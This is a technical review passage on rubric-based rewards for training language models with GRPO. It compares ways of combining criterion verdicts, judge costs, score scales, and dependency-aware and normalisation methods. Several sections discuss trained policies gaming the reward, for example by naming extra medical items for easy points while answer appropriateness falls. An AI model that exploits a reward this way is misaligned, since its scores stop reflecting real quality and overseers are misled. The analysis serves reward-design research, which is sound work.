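Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment used the policy, the judge and the two sets of prompts described earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, which had an average of 7.5 criteria, and training lasted 300 steps. (The 35.9% on HealthBench mentioned earlier came from training on other HealthBench prompts, so it is not comparable with these results.)

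| Reward used in training | Medicine (HealthBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 23.6% | 36.0% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall rating, with reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Explicit, four generic criteria | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Explicit, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8% | 30.3% |
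| Implicit, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Implicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9% | 36.6% |

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics and on both benchmarks. It also needed only 16 judge calls per prompt, one for each response, compared with about 120 when the judge considers each criterion separately.

The medical results are more convincing than the scientific ones. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, while the differences between implicit and explicit aggregation were 5 to 6 points. Gunjal and colleagues evaluated each scientific policy four times, but this measures variation between evaluations, not between training runs.

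The results are weaker evidence for the value of the rubric format itself. Implicit aggregation was 6 to 7 points better in medicine than an overall rating without a rubric, but at most 0.3 points better than an overall rating with the reference answer. Since the rubrics came from the reference answers, much of their benefit may have been due to the information they gave the judge rather than their format.

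A separate set of medical runs compared implicit aggregation with a rating based only on the prompt and response, using four judges. Adding the rubric raised the HealthBench score by 4.7 points with Qwen-7B as the judge, 0.1 with Qwen-14B, 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain was largest with the smallest judge but showed no steady trend with size. With GPT-4o-mini, implicit aggregation scored 27.9% in these runs and more than 31% in the main experiment, so other details of the set-up can matter as much as the format of the judgment.

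### Why implicit aggregation did better

Gunjal and colleagues attribute the advantage of implicit aggregation to the judge, which can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. This is plausible, but the two designs also differed in other ways. With implicit aggregation, the judge saw all the criteria together and gave a whole number from 1 to 10. With fixed weights, the judge saw the criteria one at a time, and the score was a share of the total weight.

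The weighting of errors may also have disadvantaged explicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues state that they worded pitfalls positively and gave them a positive weight, but their instructions told the rubric writer to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to make its weight negative. The bicarbonate rubric has a pitfall of this kind, which describes leaving out a warning. If the formula gave it a positive weight, a response would earn credit for the omission. A judge that saw the full rubric could infer from the label "Pitfall" that the criterion described an error. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical criteria, so it would be worth checking how the code handled them.

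Some evidence also suggests that better weights would not have helped much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the formula that combined them. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria gave consistent improvements. However, this test scored existing responses. In training, the policy adapts to the formula, so a formula that ranks existing responses well may reward quite different ones after 300 steps.

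*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training Qwen3-4B with eight responses per prompt. One model judged the responses during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the results. In medicine, explicit aggregation raised the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score for what the paper calls appropriateness, measured on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

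Replacing the separate verdicts with one judgment of the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss in appropriateness, with the criteria and optimiser unchanged. This large effect is more credible than the original comparison because a different judge was used for evaluation. The policy still remained well below the untrained model. Keeping the wording of the criteria but requiring groups of them to be met together recovered about a third of the loss. Much of the problem may therefore come from simply adding up the verdicts rather than from dividing the rubric into parts.

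The heart-medicine experiments of Ahmadi and colleagues suggest the same. Implicit aggregation beat the weighted share of criteria met by only 1.6 points, while their own formulas, which total the positive and negative verdicts separately before combining them, beat it by more than 10. Beating one formula therefore does not prove that an overall rating is better than separate verdicts in general.

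The rubric's content can matter just as much. Fu and colleagues used explicit aggregation throughout and changed only how GPT-4o wrote the criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 conversations, and its score on HealthBench-Hard ranged from 26.0% to 32.1% depending on the rubrics. The best rubrics combined criteria written from five points of view, such as those of a user, an expert and an educator. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, explicit aggregation gained 4 points in medicine when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics instead of o3-mini, about as much as a change of design would have added.

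### What separate scores add

Bhattarai and colleagues ran the largest of these rubric experiments, on roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. They used GPT-OSS-120B to turn the documents into questions, each with a source passage and 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage and the rubric, and could give partial credit on a criterion. Each training step used 64 questions, with 32 responses to each.

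On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available reward, a version fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs 41.8%, and the GRPO policy 71.7%. Performance also improved on four benchmarks that had no connection with the documents:

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

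The same model scored the training and test responses, so the 71.7% shows that the policy learned to satisfy this judge. The transfer results are better evidence of real improvement because they don't depend on the judge. However, the original model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, and some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. All the results come from one training run, and none of the runs used an overall rating, so the experiment shows that separate scores can work but not that they work better than an overall rating.

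Bhattarai and colleagues' argument for preferring them is mathematical. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have variance $\tau^2$, the error in the weighted average has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria, which equals the actual number when the weights are equal. For seven criteria, three with a weight of 1.0, two with 0.7 and two with 0.3, it is 6.0.

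This makes separate scores less noisy than an overall rating only if the rating's error is large enough. A judge that gets 10% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each criterion and 0.12 on the weighted average of these seven. An overall rating that is typically off by one point on a scale from 1 to 10 has an error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* found errors of about one point for some reworded travel plans. If both methods spread the responses equally widely, they are about equally reliable.

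Independence is also a strong assumption. If a confident tone raises the judge's scores on every criterion, its errors are correlated, and the earlier formula for a panel of judges applies with $M_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $K$. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.23. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors don't average out.

Separate scores can also allow finer distinctions between responses, though many combinations of verdicts give the same reward. Seven yes-or-no criteria have 128 possible combinations, but these produce only 8 different rewards if the criteria have equal weights, fewer than a 10-point rating would. With the weights in the example, they produce 24.

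*Rubric as Reward* (ICLR 2026), a study of logical reasoning, tested the effect of splitting up a reward when most of the scoring needs no judge. Its rubric had five criteria. A program could check the answer, the format and, using the theorem prover Z3, the validity of each step. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, required judgment. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under five reward conditions and tested it on 166 hard problems from the FOLIO and ProntoQA benchmarks.

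Rewards built from separate, machine-checkable criteria did best, with 51.8% accuracy. They beat the baseline by 6.6 points and also beat a single composite of the same verification signals. The lead over the baseline is about 11 problems, which chance could explain. GRPO uses only one number per response, so splitting a reward into criteria can help only if it changes that number for some responses. The improvement over the composite must therefore come from how the criteria were scored or combined.

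The study also found that training improved scores on the machine-checkable criteria, while scores on the two criteria that required judgment fell. Policies with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in the quality of their reasoning. Scoring each criterion separately revealed both patterns, which supports doing so for evaluation even when the training reward is a single rating.

### The cost of asking about each criterion

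Explicit aggregation can use one call for all the criteria instead of a separate call for each. The judge reads the whole rubric and returns a list of verdicts, which a formula then combines. The table compares the compute required for a group of eight responses and a rubric of ten criteria, assuming that the prompt and response together have 1,000 tokens and each criterion has 40.

| What each call returns | Calls for the group | Tokens read per response |
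|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 8 | 1,000 |
| One rating, whole rubric | 8 | 1,400 |
| All ten verdicts | 8 | 1,400 |
| Up to four verdicts | 24 | 3,400 |
| One verdict | 80 | 10,400 |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more mainly because the judge has to read the same response again each time. Services that charge less for repeated text reduce this cost, and parallel calls reduce the waiting time. Fu and colleagues made one call per criterion in this way, with up to 35 criteria per prompt before they removed duplicates.

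Bhattarai and colleagues scored all the criteria in one call, but each training step still needed 2,048 judge calls, which took up most of the running time. Scoring one criterion per call would have raised this to between 10,240 and 20,480 calls, each with a source passage of up to 50,000 characters. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) scored up to four criteria per call. It used the same verdicts for every formula it compared, so differences between the formulas can't come from the judge.

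Judging criteria together is cheaper than judging them separately, but it changes the verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that accuracy and agreement between repeated calls each fell in seven of eight settings when criteria were judged together. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became more lenient, and how much depended on a criterion's position in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested six judges and recommends judging criteria singly or in small batches when the budget allows.

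Leniency of this kind does more harm in GRPO than a constant bonus, which would cancel when the trainer subtracts the group mean. A lenient judge gives extra credit only to responses that fail a criterion. If it passes 30% of the responses that fail and all of those that meet the criterion, the expected score difference between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 0.7. When leniency depends on a criterion's position in the list, the order also affects how much each criterion counts.

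Another reason for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria one at a time mainly for this reason, citing research on human raters and related findings about LLM judges. A halo effect would correlate the errors in the scores, which would remove much of the benefit of averaging them. *An Inspectable LLM Council* prefers a single call because it gives the judge the whole answer as context for every verdict, but separate calls can include the whole answer too. They leave out the other criteria, which help only if they clarify what a criterion means.

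The training comparisons between implicit and explicit aggregation changed both how the judge applied the rubric and how its judgments became a reward. Training three policies would separate the two effects. For the first two, a single judge call would return all the verdicts and then an overall rating. One policy would train on the weighted sum of the verdicts and the other on the rating. The third would train on the same weighted sum, but with verdicts from separate calls. If the policy trained on the rating was still the best according to a reference judge, the problem would be the formula for combining the verdicts. If the policy trained with separate calls matched it, the problem would be the quality of the single-call verdicts, and the extra calls might be worthwhile.

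## How adding up criteria can misrank responses

Once the judge has scored each criterion, the simplest reward is the plain average, which needs no labelled data and is easy to inspect. Weights set by hand don't reliably improve on it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested this on PointRubric, a benchmark with four responses per prompt. Its six criteria are two hard requirements with a weight of 3 and four softer ones with a weight of 1. The correct ranking used these same weights, but putting them into the reward still made the ranking less accurate than equal weights did in four of ten combinations of judge and method, and changed nothing in two. Weights learned from labelled examples helped in nine of the ten, but most trainers have no such labels.

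One reason is that a criterion's influence depends on the size of the judge's scores as well as on its weight. The size of the scores depends on how the judge expresses its verdict.

### Yes or no, probability or log-odds

For a yes-or-no criterion, a trainer can use the verdict itself (1 or 0), the probability that the judge assigns to a yes, or the log-odds:

$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

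Log-odds of 0 mean that the judge is undecided, and every 2.3 points multiply the odds of a yes by ten. The choice of scale can change the ranking, as an example with two criteria shows:

| Response | Log-odds on the two criteria | Average verdict | Average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 5 |
| B | 1, 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 3 |
| C | 12, −3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 4.5 |

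Adding up the yes/no verdicts gives A and B the same score, although the judge is much less confident about B. Adding up log-odds gives them different scores but ranks C above B, because one extremely confident yes outweighs a no in C's total.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit version of the probability, with most of the ranking information discarded. *SERPO* (2026) uses probabilities as GRPO rewards because hard verdicts create ties. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that, with two judges and two benchmarks, 57% to 94% of the probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so the average probability was often little more than a count of yeses. When the better response of a pair had received fewer yeses, using probabilities corrected the order in at most 15% of cases.

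### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

Let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if response $i$ really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. The criterion's reward gain $\Delta_k$ is the judge's average score for responses with $Y_{ik} = 1$ minus its average for those with $Y_{ik} = 0$. A criterion with weight $w_k$ therefore affects the reward in proportion to $w_k \Delta_k$. On PointRubric, when the scores were log-odds from Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had quite different influence on the reward.

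To see how this affects rankings, write each score as

$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $a_k$ is the average score for responses that fail the criterion and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is what remains. Comparing two responses cancels $a_k$. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, $K$ the number of criteria and $S_i$ the number that response $i$ meets, replacing $\Delta_k$ with $\bar\Delta + (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$ gives

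$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose three criteria have gains of 6, 1 and 1. Response $i$ meets the two low-gain criteria and response $j$ meets only the high-gain one. With no residuals, the base signal puts $i$ ahead by 8/9, but the imbalance puts $j$ ahead by 20/9, so $i$ ends up 4/3 behind $j$ despite meeting twice as many criteria.

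The imbalance can also help when the better response, meaning the one that meets more criteria, meets the high-gain ones. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the log-odds ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one. These figures cover the 303 of 417 groups in which every criterion had both a response that met it and one that didn't, since the gain is undefined otherwise. If the high-gain criterion were the most important one, as a safe dose might be, the imbalance could favour the response a doctor would prefer.

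### Equalising the gains

An attempt to fix this by rescaling the scores lowered the share of PointRubric groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%. The rescaling subtracts $a_k$ from each score and divides the result by $\Delta_k$, so that failing a criterion scores 0 on average and meeting it scores 1. This requires the true labels, so it can test the idea but is not a usable method.

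*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* explains that dividing by a small gain magnifies the residual. If the typical residual is 0.5 on every criterion, dividing by gains of 6 and 1 turns it into 0.08 and 0.5. A low gain often means that the judge can hardly tell whether a response meets the criterion, so equalising the gains gives the judge's guesses as much influence as its confident verdicts.

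The size of the fall may be partly an artefact of the rescaling, though. If all the responses in a group meet a criterion, or none do, there is no gain to divide by, and the experiment left those scores unchanged. Raw log-odds with gains of around 22 were then combined with scores rescaled to a gain of 1, so random variation on a criterion that didn't distinguish the responses could outweigh the criteria that did. This affected 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups and 444 of the 565 groups in RubricHub-6, a benchmark with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt.

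Probabilities already have gains of about 0.7, so they suffer less from this problem, and their accuracy fell less. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge on RubricHub-6, equalising lowered accuracy by 15.0 points for log-odds and 5.5 points for probabilities. A trainer without labels can instead rescale each criterion by its spread within the group, which raises separate questions about when to normalise.

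### Clipping extreme scores

Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), which the same paper proposes, limits how far any one score can move the reward, though it leaves the gains unequal. It sorts all the log-odds scores in a group, across every response and criterion, and tries each way of splitting them into a low part and a high part. It chooses the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and the median of their part. The two medians become a floor and a ceiling, and DCC moves any score outside them to the nearer limit before averaging as usual. It needs no labels and sets new limits for every group.

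For responses A, B and C above, the floor is −3 and the ceiling is 5. C's score of 12 is lowered to 5, so its average drops from 4.5 to 1 and B overtakes it. But the method can fail in such a small group. If C had scored 20, the best split would put that score in a part of its own. The floor would then be 5 and the ceiling 20, and C would come first. A single outlier is unlikely to cause this failure among the 24 scores of a PointRubric group.

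Clipping doesn't always reverse an imbalance either. Suppose the scores in the example with gains of 6, 1 and 1 are ±3 on the first criterion and ±0.5 on the others. In a group containing only those two responses, DCC reduces the wrong response's lead from 4/3 to 1/2 but doesn't remove it.

The table gives the percentage of groups in which each method ranked every response correctly:

| Score | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
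|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Probability | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Log-odds | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Log-odds with DCC | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Yes-or-no scores do badly partly because this measure counts a tie as an error. In GRPO, a tie between two responses loses information, but it doesn't push the policy towards the worse one.

DCC's lead is mostly small. With Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, it ranked one more group correctly than probabilities did, and on the benchmark's separate test set it scored 81.0%, against 81.6% for plain log-odds. Nearly all of DCC's benefit comes from the ceiling. Across the four settings, clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

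The "ground truth" labels are also fallible. According to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the PointRubric labels are GPT-4o's verdicts, and a human audit agreed with 90.9% of them by weight. The benchmark also includes deliberately good and bad responses to each prompt, which should be easier to rank than eight samples from one policy.

The gain was much larger in training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria, using eight responses per prompt and Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, which a different model grades, the policy scored 43.3 before training. After training, it averaged 45.8 with log-odds, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with DCC over three runs, and the runs for each method varied by less than half a point.

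Probabilities and log-odds ranked responses about equally well in the offline tests, so ranking accuracy can't explain the 2.7 points between them. The gap probably arises because GRPO uses the distances between rewards as well as their order. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second-best response has an advantage of +0.45. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 30, the order is the same but its advantage is −0.49, so training makes that response less likely. Bounded scores prevent this. None of the runs used yes-or-no verdicts, which are also bounded and would tie less often with 31 criteria than with six. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain requires graded scores.

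### When one criterion depends on another

Adding up criteria can misrank responses even when every verdict is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in a weighted-sum reward. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore make up for a missing recommendation by naming more items. Changing the weights did not solve the problem.

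The paper's own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. A response receives a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This shifts the incentive from collecting easy points to completing a stage. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Improving on the third then adds 75% as much expected reward as it would in a plain sum. If the policy meets each of the first two 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 243% as much.

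ProRubric recovered nearly 40% of the appropriateness lost with a plain sum, about as much as a single judgment of the whole list did. One reason it didn't recover more is that it still adds up the scores for its groups of criteria, so extra material can still raise a response's score. Merging all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group would prevent that, but when the researchers tried it, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses gave no training signal.

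GEAR, the method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduces credit more gradually. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and its rubric and gives each criterion a role, such as core requirement, optional extra or penalty. It then marks which criteria depend on which others and how strongly. A program checks the links and removes any loops. Each type of link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit the dependent criterion keeps if its precondition fails. This factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the second criterion applies only if the first holds.

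During training, the judge gives criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. Starting with criteria that have no preconditions, GEAR replaces this score with

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the preconditions of $i$. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with $\hat q_i$ in place of $p_i$. In one of the paper's examples, concluding that low potassium is probably not the cause of a symptom depends strongly on explaining that the patient's potassium level is normal. If the judge scores the conclusion at 0.9 and the explanation at 0.1, the conclusion earns $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.25. With an explanation scored at 0.95, it earns 0.86.

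GEAR was tested by training policies with GRPO, using three runs for each result. Compared with a plain sum, it raised the average score across medical, writing and legal benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing all credit whenever a precondition failed did worse than the plain sum, scoring about 64 for both models, presumably because one mistaken verdict could cancel several correct ones. The benefit also depended on sensible links, since it disappeared when they were randomly rearranged. Other evaluators found gains of 5 to 6 points, and in a blind comparison people preferred GEAR's responses in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

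A simpler fix, which writes the precondition into each dependent criterion and keeps the plain sum, achieved about half of GEAR's gain. It raised the average for the two models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

GEAR also discards a lot of legitimate credit. When the judge found both a criterion and its precondition met, the criterion kept only 27% of its score on average, or 65% in a smaller set of cases labelled by people. Under GEAR's formula, such a criterion would keep at least half its score if it had only one precondition and that precondition had none of its own, so the loss probably comes from long chains of preconditions or from criteria with several preconditions.

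Activation links can also be dangerous. In one example from the instructions for building the graph, a response is penalised for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy only if it mentions that the patient is pregnant. A response that overlooked the pregnancy and recommended the drug would escape the penalty. The penalty should apply whenever the patient is pregnant, even if the response doesn't mention it.

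### When criteria overlap

If two criteria reward nearly the same thing, a sum counts it twice. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a criterion redundant if removing it would change the points but not what the rubric evaluates. A criterion can depend on another without being redundant. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks measure different things.

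*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) deals with overlapping criteria while the rubric is being written. In its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. One filter rejects any new criterion that favours a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and another rejects any that largely repeats an existing criterion. The process stops after 15 rejections. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

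RRD then reduces the weights of criteria whose scores tend to move together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores, the weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For two criteria with a correlation of 0.8 and an independent third, all with equal variance, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The overlapping pair together counts about 1.5 times as much as the third criterion, instead of twice as much under equal weights. The correction is only partial, since even two near-perfect copies would together count about 1.4 times as much as the third.

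However, criteria can be correlated without being redundant. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria designed to be distinct had an average correlation of about 0.60, yet each still contributed to the decision to accept a piece of work. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates a single underlying quality for each response, which explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Criteria often agree because good responses tend to be good in several ways, so giving less weight to those that agree may reduce the influence of the best indicators of quality.

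Fu and colleagues object to merging similar criteria because if an expert and a user independently ask for the same thing, it is probably important. They remove only exact duplicates. But repetition is an unreliable sign of importance, because a language model may also repeat a criterion by accident. Merging similar criteria and giving the result a higher weight would keep the emphasis and make it explicit.

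*Rubric Dropout* (2026) handles overlap between criteria during training. It drops criteria at random so that the policy can't rely on any one of them, and it drops similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 30% chance of being dropped, dropping them independently removes the requirement 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% when they are dropped together.

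RRD improved both offline judgments and trained policies. JudgeBench and PPE measure how often a judge picks the better of two responses. BiGGen Bench scores the answers a policy writes, and the policy here was Qwen3-4B after training on 4,000 chat prompts.

| Rubric and weights | JudgeBench (GPT-4o) | PPE (GPT-4o) | BiGGen Bench (trained policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric or training | 55.6% | 67.1% | 77.9% |
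| Ordinary rubric | 66.8% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 81.3% |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| RRD, correlation-adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 82.8% |

The correlation-adjusted weights came first on all three. Weights chosen by a language model beat equal weights offline but not after training, and the same happened with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Shen and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B's training reward rose by up to 160% with their method, compared with 10% to 20% with earlier rubric methods. These figures are weak evidence about quality, because each method measured its reward with its own rubric.

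More criteria can also worsen the problem of easy points. In one example, the task is to write a sales email about website speed that is as short as possible. RRD expanded the rubric from 7 criteria to 30, which reward case studies, statistics and a metaphor, among other things. Two of them cover search rankings, an overlap that the filter missed. The original rubric discouraged implementation details, but the final one rewards mentioning specific technologies such as caching. A policy could earn most of these points only by ignoring the request for a short email.

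### Offline accuracy and trained policies

A more accurate judge may also train a worse policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained simple classifiers to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal activations of Qwen3 models. It then used the classifiers' probabilities as GRPO rewards on scientific questions, and GPT-4o graded the resulting policies.

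| Size of the judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Trained policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The larger judges scored more of the policy's responses close to the limits, which left GRPO with smaller differences to learn from. The paper suggests this as a possible explanation, and it fits how probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Each judge trained only one policy, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

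Offline tests would be more informative if they used groups of responses from the policy itself and compared advantages as well as rankings. Scoring the same groups with a reference judge would show how often each method gives a response an advantage with the wrong sign, and how large those errors are. The tests should compare the plain average, DCC, GEAR, and DCC combined with GEAR, because the two methods address different faults. DCC limits extreme scores but doesn't account for preconditions, while GEAR needs scores between 0 and 1 and can't detect when the judge is overconfident. Rescaling DCC's clipped scores to that range would make them usable in GEAR without another call to the judge.

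## Whether to normalise before or after adding the criteria

DCC and GEAR change the criterion scores but still add them up before GRPO compares the responses. A trainer can reverse the order by normalising each criterion's scores within the group and then adding the results. Write $s_{ik}$ for the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for that criterion's mean and standard deviation in the group. The advantage of response $i$ is then

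$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(s_{ik}-\mu_k)}{\sigma} \ \text{ when summing first,} \qquad \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(s_{ik}-\mu_k)}{\sigma_k} \ \text{ when normalising first,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted totals. Summing first divides every criterion by the same number, so the weights keep the proportions that the rubric gave them. Normalising first in effect replaces each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$, which changes from group to group. The less the responses differ on a criterion, the more each point on it counts.

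As with the overall standard deviation, the effect is mild for yes-or-no verdicts but has no limit for graded scores.

### The argument from lost distinctions

The main case for normalising first comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026), short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. Its first example has two responses and two yes-or-no criteria.

| Criteria met by the two responses | Sum first | Normalise first |
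|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version gives 1 and 2 instead of 0.7071 and 1.4142.)

Liu and colleagues argue that a lead of two criteria should produce a stronger update than a lead of one, but summing the criteria before normalising gives both leads the same advantages. In a group of two, however, the difference in update strength affects only how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts, which is the earlier question of whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. Summing first without that division also distinguishes the two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 for a lead of one and ±1 for a lead of two.

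In larger groups, normalising first can also give different advantages to responses to the same prompt that have equal total scores. In the original example with responses A to D, summing first gave A, B and C the same advantage of +0.58. Normalising first gives +0.73, +0.42, +0.42 and −1.58. A, the only accurate response, now ranks first because accuracy was rarer than completeness in this group, not because accuracy matters more. If C had been accurate and incomplete instead, B would have been the only complete response and would have had +0.73, while A would have had +0.42, although neither had changed.

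Liu and colleagues also expect normalising first to give nonzero advantages in some groups where every response has the same total, but the advantages in their example are still zero. Two responses meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second, so all the totals are 1. Each response's score on the second criterion is 1 minus its score on the first, so its two normalised scores cancel exactly. The same happens in any group where every response meets exactly one of two yes-or-no criteria.

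With three criteria, the claim can hold. If A meets only the first criterion, B only the second, and C and D only the third, normalising first gives A and B +0.15 and C and D −0.15. Whether this is an improvement depends on the weights. If the three criteria are equally important, the four responses are equally good and should tie.

GDPO finishes with batch-wide scaling. (It also subtracts the batch mean, which is already zero.) The scaling stops advantages from growing as the designer adds criteria, because the sum of $K$ uncorrelated normalised scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt K$. Without this step, some of the NVIDIA runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to models that design molecules, also found the step important for stable training.

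### The argument from mismatched scales

A few months earlier, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) had proposed the same normalisation, without the batch-wide step, for a different reason. It showed that summing first makes the advantage depend most on the criteria whose scores vary most. For uncorrelated criteria in a very large group, the correlation between criterion $k$ and the advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, the criterion's standard deviation divided by that of the summed score. If two criteria have standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising first makes both 0.71; for $K$ equally weighted criteria, each correlation is $1/\sqrt K$. Multiplying one criterion's scores by ten then has no effect on the advantages, so a designer can combine scores without first putting them on a common scale.

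*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that criteria with equal spread can still have unequal influence on the advantage, because the correlations between them remain. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, the formula in *MO-GRPO* gives each of the first two a correlation of 0.84 with the advantage and the third only 0.47. If several criteria in a rubric measure the same quality, that quality therefore still counts more heavily.

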